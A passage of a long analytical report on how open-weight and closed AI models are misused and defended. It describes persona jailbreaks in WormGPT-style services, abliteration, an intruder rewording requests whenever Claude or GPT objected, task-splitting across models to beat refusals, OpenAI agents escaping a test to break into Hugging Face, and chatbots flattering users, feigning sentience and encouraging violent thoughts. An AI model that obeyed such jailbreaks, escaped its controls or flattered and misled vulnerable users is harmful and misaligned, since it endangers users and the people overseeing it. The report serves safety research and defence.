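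Others hijack AI services that someone else pays for. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people looking for models they could use. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), hijacking a model saves the attacker money, keeps them anonymous and avoids account bans. The targets include companies' own open models and systems that pass requests to paid closed ones, so a hijacker may not know or care which kind they have found.

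Criminal services that sell "uncensored" AI promise to spare their customers this work. Many use the name WormGPT, after a service that appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open model. Typical prices are €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private set-up, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The security firm Cato Networks examined two of the newer versions and found that one ran on xAI's closed model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. In both cases, the sellers had used a persona jailbreak. They used a system prompt to give the model a new character and tell it to ignore its rules, without altering the weights.

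They may not have got even that much. In December 2026, Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reported on a similar service whose source code had leaked. Researchers from the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University found an ordinary Mistral model inside, instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. It answered questions by paraphrasing public articles, and its advertised ability to write viruses that change their own code didn't exist. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

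These services are weak evidence of how good a hosted stripped model could be. Nothing technical prevents someone from abliterating a leading open model and renting out access to it, and GLM-5.3 shows that the edit is affordable. But customers have no easy way to check what they are buying, and a seller willing to help criminals may also be willing to cheat them. Customers also risk exposure. A breach of one WormGPT service revealed the emails, payment details and subscription levels of roughly 19,000 users.

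### Weapons and terrorism

Hacking suits this kind of test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is much harder, and there is less evidence on open models.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. It trained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and to refuse nothing. The altered model answered long written questions well and knew a good deal of the practical detail that textbooks leave out, but it was much worse than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible.

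That conclusion depends on which other models were available. Comparing each new release only with existing open models can make every step look small, even if the steps add up to a large change. The models in OpenAI's comparison, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, are also several generations old. The test is still useful as a method, since few developers have tried to find out what their own model could do if someone retrained it.

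Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, ran a broader but simpler test in 2026. It put harmful questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and compared their answers with what a similar web search would find. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the ordinary models, whether the weights were open didn't reliably predict how safely a model behaved. The testers graded written answers and didn't check whether anyone could act on them, so the results don't measure how much difference the models' help would make.

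### Good reasons to want a model that complies

Security testers need to find flaws and show that an attacker could exploit them, and a closed model may refuse to help. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini say that open refusals bother them less than hidden restrictions, which make a model perform worse at security work without the user knowing. Their company, Hacktron, sells AI security testing, so they have a commercial reason to want models that don't refuse. The complaint is still reasonable, because testers who don't know about the restrictions may tell a client that a system is safe when it isn't.

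Open models have also helped in an emergency. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle, the chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, says it did so because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted by The Next Web, thinks this exaggerates the benefit, because criminals can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can.

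AISI warns about open weights but also relies on them. Some safety research, including the research on the Assistant Axis and refusal directions, requires access to a model's activations or weights. AISI adds that with open weights, users can keep their data on their own machines and nobody can change or withdraw the model they depend on.

This independence is also the basis of an argument about power. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, they and the governments that regulate them decide who may use AI and for what. A closed provider can cut off a journalist, a rival business or a whole country. Open weights let people and states without a leading AI company run capable systems under their own control. But governments then can't switch off the models for anyone who runs them, whether dissidents or extortionists. Supporters of open models can accept this and still argue that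 the harm from misuse is limited and that the harm from concentrated power could be much worse. How convincing that is depends on how dangerous the released model is and whether defenders can get something equally good.

### What misusers have used

The best-known cases of serious misuse involve closed models. According to The Record, OpenAI reported in mid-2025 that groups linked to governments including Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used ChatGPT to write malicious software, produce disinformation and research possible targets. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to break a complex operation into smaller tasks and carry out most of them. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the automated share at 80% to 90%. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group, which could presumably have paid to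 run any open model.

A much less capable offender also chose closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which studied his files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and left the models to identify weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. He claimed the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and continued.

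He may not have needed a closed model. The ones he used were among the best available and rarely hindered him, so he had little reason to try alternatives. Uren argues that he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own computer. Nobody has tested that claim, and a model of that size may need clearer instructions than he gave. But AISI's comparison makes a weaker version of the claim plausible, since GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 in the long simulated attack only seven months after Opus 4.5 came out.

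Forum discussions suggest that experienced criminals have begun switching to open-weight models. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and Bitsight saw skilled members moving towards them. On Chinese- and Russian-language forums, members ranked models by how readily they complied, and some used abliteration. WormGPT and similar brands, which mostly appeal to buyers without such skills, became slightly less popular.

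Users of the same forums still want access to closed models. Jailbreaking was still the most popular AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. One seller advertised MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool that uses stolen access keys to run OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models at the key owners' expense. The seller claimed the tool had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this. People don't usually steal something they could replace with a free alternative that is just as good, so closed models probably still offer some of these criminals better results or less trouble.

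The operators who sent instructions to Symantec's decoy had prepared for models that might refuse. Their prompt told the model to act as a companion devoted to them, for whom refusing would be a betrayal. An abliterated model wouldn't need this instruction, but the operators couldn't choose which models they hijacked, and some would have had their refusals intact.

Terrorism cases are harder to interpret. By the summer of 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's tracker had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance. They involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The totals don't separate open models from closed ones, or show whether the attackers could have managed without AI. The Positive Technologies study is similarly broad. It found that models acted largely on their own in five of 55 recorded uses of AI in cyberattacks, but those five included legal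 searches for flaws and tests that went wrong.

### What the record leaves out

Closed services keep logs of what people ask, and their operators can publish what they find, whereas private use of an open model leaves few traces. The recorded cases came to light in quite different ways:

| Case | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Claude (closed) | The operator discovered and disclosed it |
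| Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Claude and GPT-5.2 (closed) | Researchers received a copy of the intruder's files |
| Two WormGPT versions | Grok (closed) and Mixtral (open) | Researchers examined products on sale |
| "Hacker AI" service | Mistral (open) | Its source code leaked |
| Attacks through hijacked models | Whatever was exposed | The attackers contacted a decoy |

None of the offenders in the table was secretly using a model at home that had been stripped of its safeguards. The closest example is the Islamic State supporter with the "uncensored" model, who was discovered only after boasting about it in a chat room.

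The public record of misuse could be misleading, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one in 20 cases of misuse on closed services becomes public, but only one in 200 on private machines. If the public record contained 40 closed cases and 8 private ones, closed models would seem five times as popular with misusers. The real totals would be 800 closed cases (40 × 20) and 1,600 private ones (8 × 200). Nobody knows the true rates of detection, so we can't tell from the number of published cases which kind of model misusers prefer.

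The record also overrepresents careless people. The intruder in Addis Ababa edited his CV on the computer he was using for the attacks, which gave researchers his full name and location. Someone careful enough to run a model privately is less likely to make that mistake. Forum posts avoid some of this bias because people write them before anyone is caught, but they show only what criminals talk about. Mentions of ransomware on the forums Bitsight studied fell by 49% in the same period, and Bitsight thinks part of the fall was due to discussions moving to private channels.

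The record is incomplete, but it shows that some people with serious aims and plenty of resources chose closed models. That doesn't mean they had no alternative, especially since the closed models were so easy to misuse. Tests of ability are better evidence of whether they needed closed models, and the results vary by crime. Open models are probably already good enough for most fraud and for attacks on badly maintained systems. For attacks on well-defended software, a misuser without access to closed models loses several months, or perhaps a year if they can't rent large machines, and defenders can use that time. For biological weapons, there is too little evidence to say whether an open model with its safeguards removed would be an adequate substitute, or whether a closed model would help enough for a misuser to need a substitute.

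## What does a stable persona add to a closed service's defences against misuse?

Someone who asks a closed service for help with a crime has to get past other defences besides the model's character. Classifiers, separate programs that detect harmful text, monitor the conversation and can cut it off. The operator watches accounts for abuse, bans some, and can reserve the strongest capabilities for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without these defences, as people already do with open-weight models.

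A stable persona reduces misuse only when it stops an attempt that the service's other defences would have let through, and when the person behind that attempt can't get equally good help elsewhere.

### What the model's character catches

The classifiers Anthropic describes focus on a few high-risk subjects, mainly hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model's character affects every conversation, including ones outside those subjects, such as stalking or blackmail.

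Recent Claude models usually decline openly harmful requests. Claude Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of them, slightly fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of its system card. Other companies' services vary widely. In March 2026, CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks, and IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped. According to dev.ua, Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused. Only Claude tried to talk the user out of violence.

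A model that stays in character can ask what a request is for or try to change the user's mind, which a classifier that blocks answers can't do. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

A model's persona can also hold steady while its judgement gets worse. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model from September 2026, reports that it cooperated somewhat more readily and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results suggest that Mythos 5.1 was a little more trusting in its ordinary character, not that it had lost its persona.

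### What classifiers catch

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. One classifier checked the user's messages, and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Even if a jailbreak gave the model a new character, the second classifier could stop a harmful answer, because it checked only the answer's text.

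Judging the answer alone left a weakness, since coded language can look innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier read the question and answer together. Their latest version works in two stages to keep costs down. First, a probe computes a weighted sum of the model's own activations, which takes almost no extra computing. If the result is high enough, a separate model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

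final score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (separate model's score)

The two parts tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The researchers also had testers try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, the testers found one attack that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the questions. No attack worked on all eight. The older design had failed 13 times in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four failures, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts outside the reward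 scheme had also found jailbreaks that worked across the questions on an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attackers who get a disguised request past a classifier may still get a worse answer, because the disguise makes the model less able to answer well. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

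On these weapons questions, a steadier persona may add little protection beyond a good classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models and didn't expect the choice of model to matter much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. They don't report a direct test, which would put the same classifiers around an ordinary model and its helpful-only version and let attackers try both.

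The persona probably matters more for hacking, where classifiers are much more likely to get in the way of honest work. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's classifiers intervened 42% of the time on one coding benchmark with Claude Fable 5, but 5% of the time with Opus 5. Anthropic had decided to let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, though it still blocks the same work on finished programs, which attackers do more often. Each time a company relaxes a classifier to help honest programmers, it relies more on the model's own judgement.

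### Watching accounts and vetting customers

Models and classifiers usually evaluate one conversation at a time. An operator that keeps records can notice when one account has asked for several parts of the same plan over a month. It can then ban the account or tell the police, which matters when someone is dangerous even without the model's help.

Monitoring doesn't prevent misuse if nobody acts on what it finds. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooting that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company didn't.

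Restricting access helps when a misuser's story is convincing. A false claim to be a security tester may persuade the model, but it shouldn't be enough to pass a check on who the customer is. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with strict classifiers and relaxes some of them in Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations. The two have identical weights, so the difference in what customers can do comes from the classifiers and the vetting. Vetting helps less if a criminal steals an approved customer's access, and criminals already trade in stolen keys to closed models.

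### When the user claims to be a researcher

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a pilot test of 27 models that collected nearly 2,500 answers, also measured how much a user's stated purpose affects whether a model complies. The models complied 17% of the time when users stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when users claimed that a request with the same technical content was for research.

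Even so, the models may have kept their personas, because a good assistant should treat a researcher differently from someone who announces a plan to hurt people. A model that ignored the stated purpose would often fail people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as the Swiss court clerks who need summaries of violent crimes. But however stable its persona is, a model usually can't tell whether a user is lying about their purpose.

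The models fully refused 57% of all requests. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway, so judging responses by their opening words would have overstated the models' safety. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. A perfectly stable persona would keep these differences between topics.

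The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, far above the 42% rate for research requests. This suggests that ordinary refusals still stop many requests when the user lies about the purpose, although two models are a small sample and the rates come from different mixes of requests.

The pilot provides less evidence about closed services, since only four of its models were closed. It covered 26 of 151 planned uses. It used single prompts in English, with no second attempt after a refusal, so it couldn't show whether a model would keep refusing in a longer conversation. Tech Against Terrorism calls the pilot's results a conservative floor, which is reasonable for compliance rates because real users can rephrase and try again.

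### Harmless questions and divided tasks

Some misuse consists of requests that a model has no reason to refuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, but not how to build a bomb. In another case, people applying for jobs under false identities used models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Writing a good cover letter is in character for a model, so a more stable persona only makes it do so more reliably.

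Misusers can also divide a task between two models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable closed model and the easy but malicious part to a weaker open one. In one test, they tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded on its own because it almost always refused, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded at most about 3% of the time because it lacked the skill. Together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time.

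The closed model helped without producing anything malicious or stepping out of character. How much it helped depended on the open model. Mixtral, which succeeded 25.3% of the time on its own, reached only 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the programs. All the models are now old, but the method requires only a capable closed model and a compliant open one.

Newer closed models are still vulnerable to this. Brown and colleagues measured it as uplift over an open model:

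uplift = (success rate when misusing the closed model) − (success rate of a weak open model alone)

The test had 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weak open models usually got wrong. GPT-5 resisted ordinary jailbreaks better than any other model tested, but its refusals were much less effective when the task was divided. Asked directly, it gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, and the best of the four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Splitting each question into innocent-looking parts raised it to 50.6%, although the weak open model did little better than guessing on its own.

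Brown and colleagues chose questions that the weak models failed, so their study shows how much splitting can add when the gap in ability between models is wide. It doesn't show how often real misusers face such a gap, or whether a correct multiple-choice answer would help anyone make a weapon.

Account monitoring is the natural defence, because the parts of a divided task may look harmful only when seen together. The researchers scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every harmful case above every harmless one. A small detector trained on examples of these attacks scored 0.76 when it judged prompts separately and 0.79 when it judged each account's most suspicious prompts together. A larger model improved more, from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms increased sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of an account's activity. The method also relies on the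 operator being able to trace all of a person's requests to one account.

### What happens after a refusal

Even when a closed model's refusal holds, it prevents harm only if the person gives up or has less success without the model.

Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a closed service, and that each would cause one unit of harm with its help. A stable persona alone stops 200 of them. If 90% of those people switch to an open model that is 90% as effective, then 180 people cause 0.9 units each, or 162 in total. The refusals have averted 200 − 162 = 38 units of harm. If only 10% switch, then 20 people cause 18 units, and the refusals have averted 182. In general,

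harm averted = n − n × s × e = n(1 − s × e)

where n is the number of people the persona stops, s is the share of them who switch, and e is how effective the open model is for them compared with the closed one.

Both cases might apply at once, to different people. Someone who has planned a fraud for months is likely to switch, while someone who asks a chatbot about violence in a moment of anger may not. If 50 of the 200 are like the first person (s = 0.9) and 150 are like the second (s = 0.1), with e still at 0.9, the harm averted is 50 × 0.19 + 150 × 0.91 = 146 units, of which 136.5 come from the less determined group.

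The capability lag changes e. As a rough model, suppose that harm is proportional to the length of task a model can complete. The earlier formula for the lag then gives e = 2^(−L/T), where L is the lag in months and T the doubling time. With T at Lyptus Research's 5.7 months, the harm averted is:

| Open model's lag | e | Harm averted if 90% switch | Harm averted if 10% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
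| None | 1.00 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 months | 0.61 | 89 | 188 |
| 5.7 months | 0.50 | 110 | 190 |
| 12 months | 0.23 | 158 | 195 |

The lag matters a lot when most people switch but hardly at all when few do. A misuser limited to a home computer is nearer the bottom of the table than one who can rent servers.

Real crimes don't fit this smooth curve. A year-old model may write a scam letter as well as the newest one, so e stays near 1 whatever the lag. For a difficult attack that only the best closed models can carry out, e is close to zero until open models catch up, and then rises quickly. If it rises to 0.9 and 90% of people switch, the harm averted falls from 200 units to 38, so a refusal mainly delays attacks of this kind.

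A refused user can also raise e by dividing a task between an open model and innocent-looking requests to the same closed service. If this raises e from 0.5 to 0.8, the harm averted when 90% switch falls from 110 units to 56.

The other defences reduce the persona's contribution further. If classifiers would have stopped 150 of the 200 people anyway, the persona matters only for the remaining 50. The results of 38 and 182 then fall to 9.5 and 45.5.

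Refusals could sometimes increase harm by moving people to models the operator can't monitor. Suppose the model helped all 200 people and monitoring caught 30% of them before they did any damage. The other 140 would cause 140 units of harm. If the model refused and 90% of the 200 switched to an open model that is 90% as effective, they would cause 162 units. This is a weak argument for letting a model comply, because it relies on the operator catching people in time and acting on what it finds. An operator can also investigate an account after a refusal.

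Nobody has measured most of these inputs. The experiments on the Assistant Axis measured how many jailbreak attempts failed when the persona held, but n counts people, and a person can try again after a failed attempt. The intruder in Addis Ababa reworded his requests whenever a model objected, and neither gave up nor switched. An operator can see that a refused user has stopped asking, but not whether they lost interest or downloaded an open model. Posts on criminal forums suggest that some skilled offenders have moved to open models, but the posts don't show what share of refused users those offenders represent. For e, there are estimates of how far open models lag on benchmarks, but none of the difference in harm.

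The overlap between the persona and the other defences would be the easiest input to measure. Developers already have helpful-only versions of their models, so they could run the same attacks on those versions and on the models that refuse, with the classifiers on and off in each case.

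## What does a stable persona do for users who mean no harm?

Most people who use a chatbot never try to change its character. They want help with a letter, or some company late at night, and they talk to whatever persona the operator supplies. It makes little difference to them that a skilled person could strip the persona from an open-weight model in minutes.

In the earlier formula, the harm a persona prevents depends on the share of people who switch to another model. Someone whose chatbot has gradually begun to agree with everything they say has not been refused anything and has no reason to switch, so the share is probably close to zero for these users. A stable persona therefore prevents almost all the harm they would suffer if it were lost.

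### When the default character is at fault

Persona stability helps these users only if the trained persona is good. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Four days later the company announced that it had withdrawn the update. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

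OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to its training. The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, and this time it gave too much weight to short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and none of them had to do anything to get the flattering version.

Greater stability would only have made the flattery more consistent. OpenAI's control of the weights helped because it let the company restore the earlier version for everyone within days.

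The pressure towards flattery hasn't gone away. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to do so got more thumbs-up than average. A developer that trains on such ratings without correcting for this will tend to produce the same fault again.

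### Long conversations

Drift is a different problem, because the model behaves well at first and then gets worse. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

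The Assistant Axis experiments produced similar failures with simulated users, but real conversations are better evidence of what happens to people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

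Romantic declarations and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. A model's safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer, or such messages may keep people talking, but the logs aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

A harmless user may become attached to a changed persona. One person asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations. This user wasn't trying to hurt anyone but was still working against the default persona.

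To separate the effect of conversation length from other causes, much of the same team built a test from 18 users' logs (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). *DelusionEval* gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and graded the model's next reply. It then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so a model's good reply never changed the course of the conversation. The main test used 589 histories of up to about 20 messages.

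OpenAI's newer models did much better than its older ones. GPT-4o endorsed delusions or behaved in related ways 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Other companies' models didn't improve as consistently with size or release date. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, expressed romantic interest or similar attachment 27.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

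Adding earlier messages from the same conversations made the results worse. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A model might be copying the bad replies in the longer transcript, so the researchers adjusted for how often the behaviour had already appeared. Even then, each extra 100 messages was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in delusional behaviour and a fall of about four points in discouraging harm.

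This is good evidence that conversation length itself matters, but most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, and with a better model, the conversation might never have got that far. The automatic grader also matched human judgements only about 78% of the time.

There is less evidence that developers can fix the problem. Activation capping, described earlier, improved the replies in two replayed conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. The company had also added break reminders and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so a better persona may not account for the whole drop.

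In a comparison that better isolates the model's effect, clinicians graded answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. These figures describe what the model wrote and don't show whether users were better off.

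### How many people are affected?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead, using 1.5 million from Claude's consumer service. Most of the researchers work for Anthropic or its academic partners on the study.

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
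| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with evidence that such distortion had occurred | 0.048% |

OpenAI has roughly 800 million weekly users, so its percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly change such low rates.

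These people showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT caused it. Many would have been unwell anyway. "AI psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which discusses whether it should be, notes that nobody has yet established a causal link. OpenAI's figures are best read as a count of the people for whom a bad reply could matter most.

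The Claude figures are closer to a measure of harm, because they account for what the chatbot wrote. It most often contributed by validating what the user already believed, and it seldom invented falsehoods. In most of the groups of conversations the researchers examined, the distortion escalated as the user built on each confirmation. The researchers think 0.048% is probably too low, since people who act on a false belief often don't come back to report it.

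Rates per conversation can't be converted directly into rates per person, because the risk is concentrated in certain topics. If each conversation carried an independent 0.076% risk, someone who had 20 a week would face a weekly risk of 1 − (1 − 0.00076)²⁰, or about 1.5%. But some potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. This resembles the pattern on the Assistant Axis, where models drifted in therapy-like conversations but remained stable while coding.

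In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. A court would have to test these claims, and even if all of them were true, seven cases wouldn't be enough to tell how often such harm occurs. Chat logs can establish more about a single case. One of the 19 users in the study of delusional spirals died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The log records what each side wrote, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without the chatbot.

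### Dependence

Even users who don't become delusional can come to rely too heavily on a flattering model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of the three-week experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

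Studies of companion chatbots as a whole have less consistent results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. It can't rule out that unhappy people sought more companionship. Almost two-thirds of the participants also dropped out, though the researchers adjusted for the dropouts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

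These findings are compatible if a chatbot's character matters more than whether someone uses one. This is only a plausible reading, because the trial was small and short and measured different things from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a majority of participants, given the choice, preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood. This weakens the assumption that harmless users won't switch models. They may not look for another model if they don't notice theirs drifting, but some would probably leave a steady assistant for a rival that flatters them. They would only need to install a different app, not edit any weights.

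### Losing a character by accident

Ordinary users of open-weight models can also lose a good persona when someone adapts the model for an innocent purpose. A school might train one on mathematics problems, or a charity might train one to sound kinder. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on everyday instructions weakens refusals. Researchers have since studied whether the training method makes a difference.

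In January 2026, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six fine-tuning objectives, the rules that determine what training rewards. They kept the subject matter and other settings the same and used harmless tasks such as school mathematics and legal questions. To measure persona drift, they checked how often the model gave answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test. The table shows the pattern for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights:

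| Objective | What the training does | Drift after the most training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the sample answers more likely | Largest |
| Direct preference optimisation | Favours a good answer over a bad one | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds requests for bad behaviour to some prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request | Clear |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Labels prompts as calling for safe or unsafe behaviour | Some |
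| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Makes good answers more likely and also favours them over bad ones | None detected |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Penalises departures from the original model | None detected |

Drift became pronounced only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, and small projects barely changed the persona under any objective.

KL-regularised fine-tuning is the easiest to understand. In simplified form, it minimises

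task error + λ × D(new model, original model)

where D measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets how much that matters. Suppose the original gives a courteous answer with probability 0.9 and a rude one with probability 0.1. If training shifts these to 0.88 and 0.12, then D = 0.88 ln(0.88/0.9) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.1) ≈ 0.002. If it shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.31, roughly 150 times as much. The model can make small adjustments almost for free but pays heavily for a change of manner that the task doesn't need.

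Vennemeyer and colleagues report that inoculation prompting made models harder to jailbreak than supervised fine-tuning did, but the persona drifted about as much under both methods. Testing only refusals would have missed this drift.

The jailbreak comparison is shaky, though. The paper describes supervised fine-tuning as one of the most vulnerable objectives, but in its own averages for mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time with that objective and 11.5% with KL-regularised fine-tuning. The persona results are clearer but narrow. Scores for toxicity, bias and truthfulness hardly changed, and a model that picks a narcissist's answer on a questionnaire won't necessarily manipulate anyone. The protection also came with lower mathematics scores. After 800,000 tokens, ORPO reached 60.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

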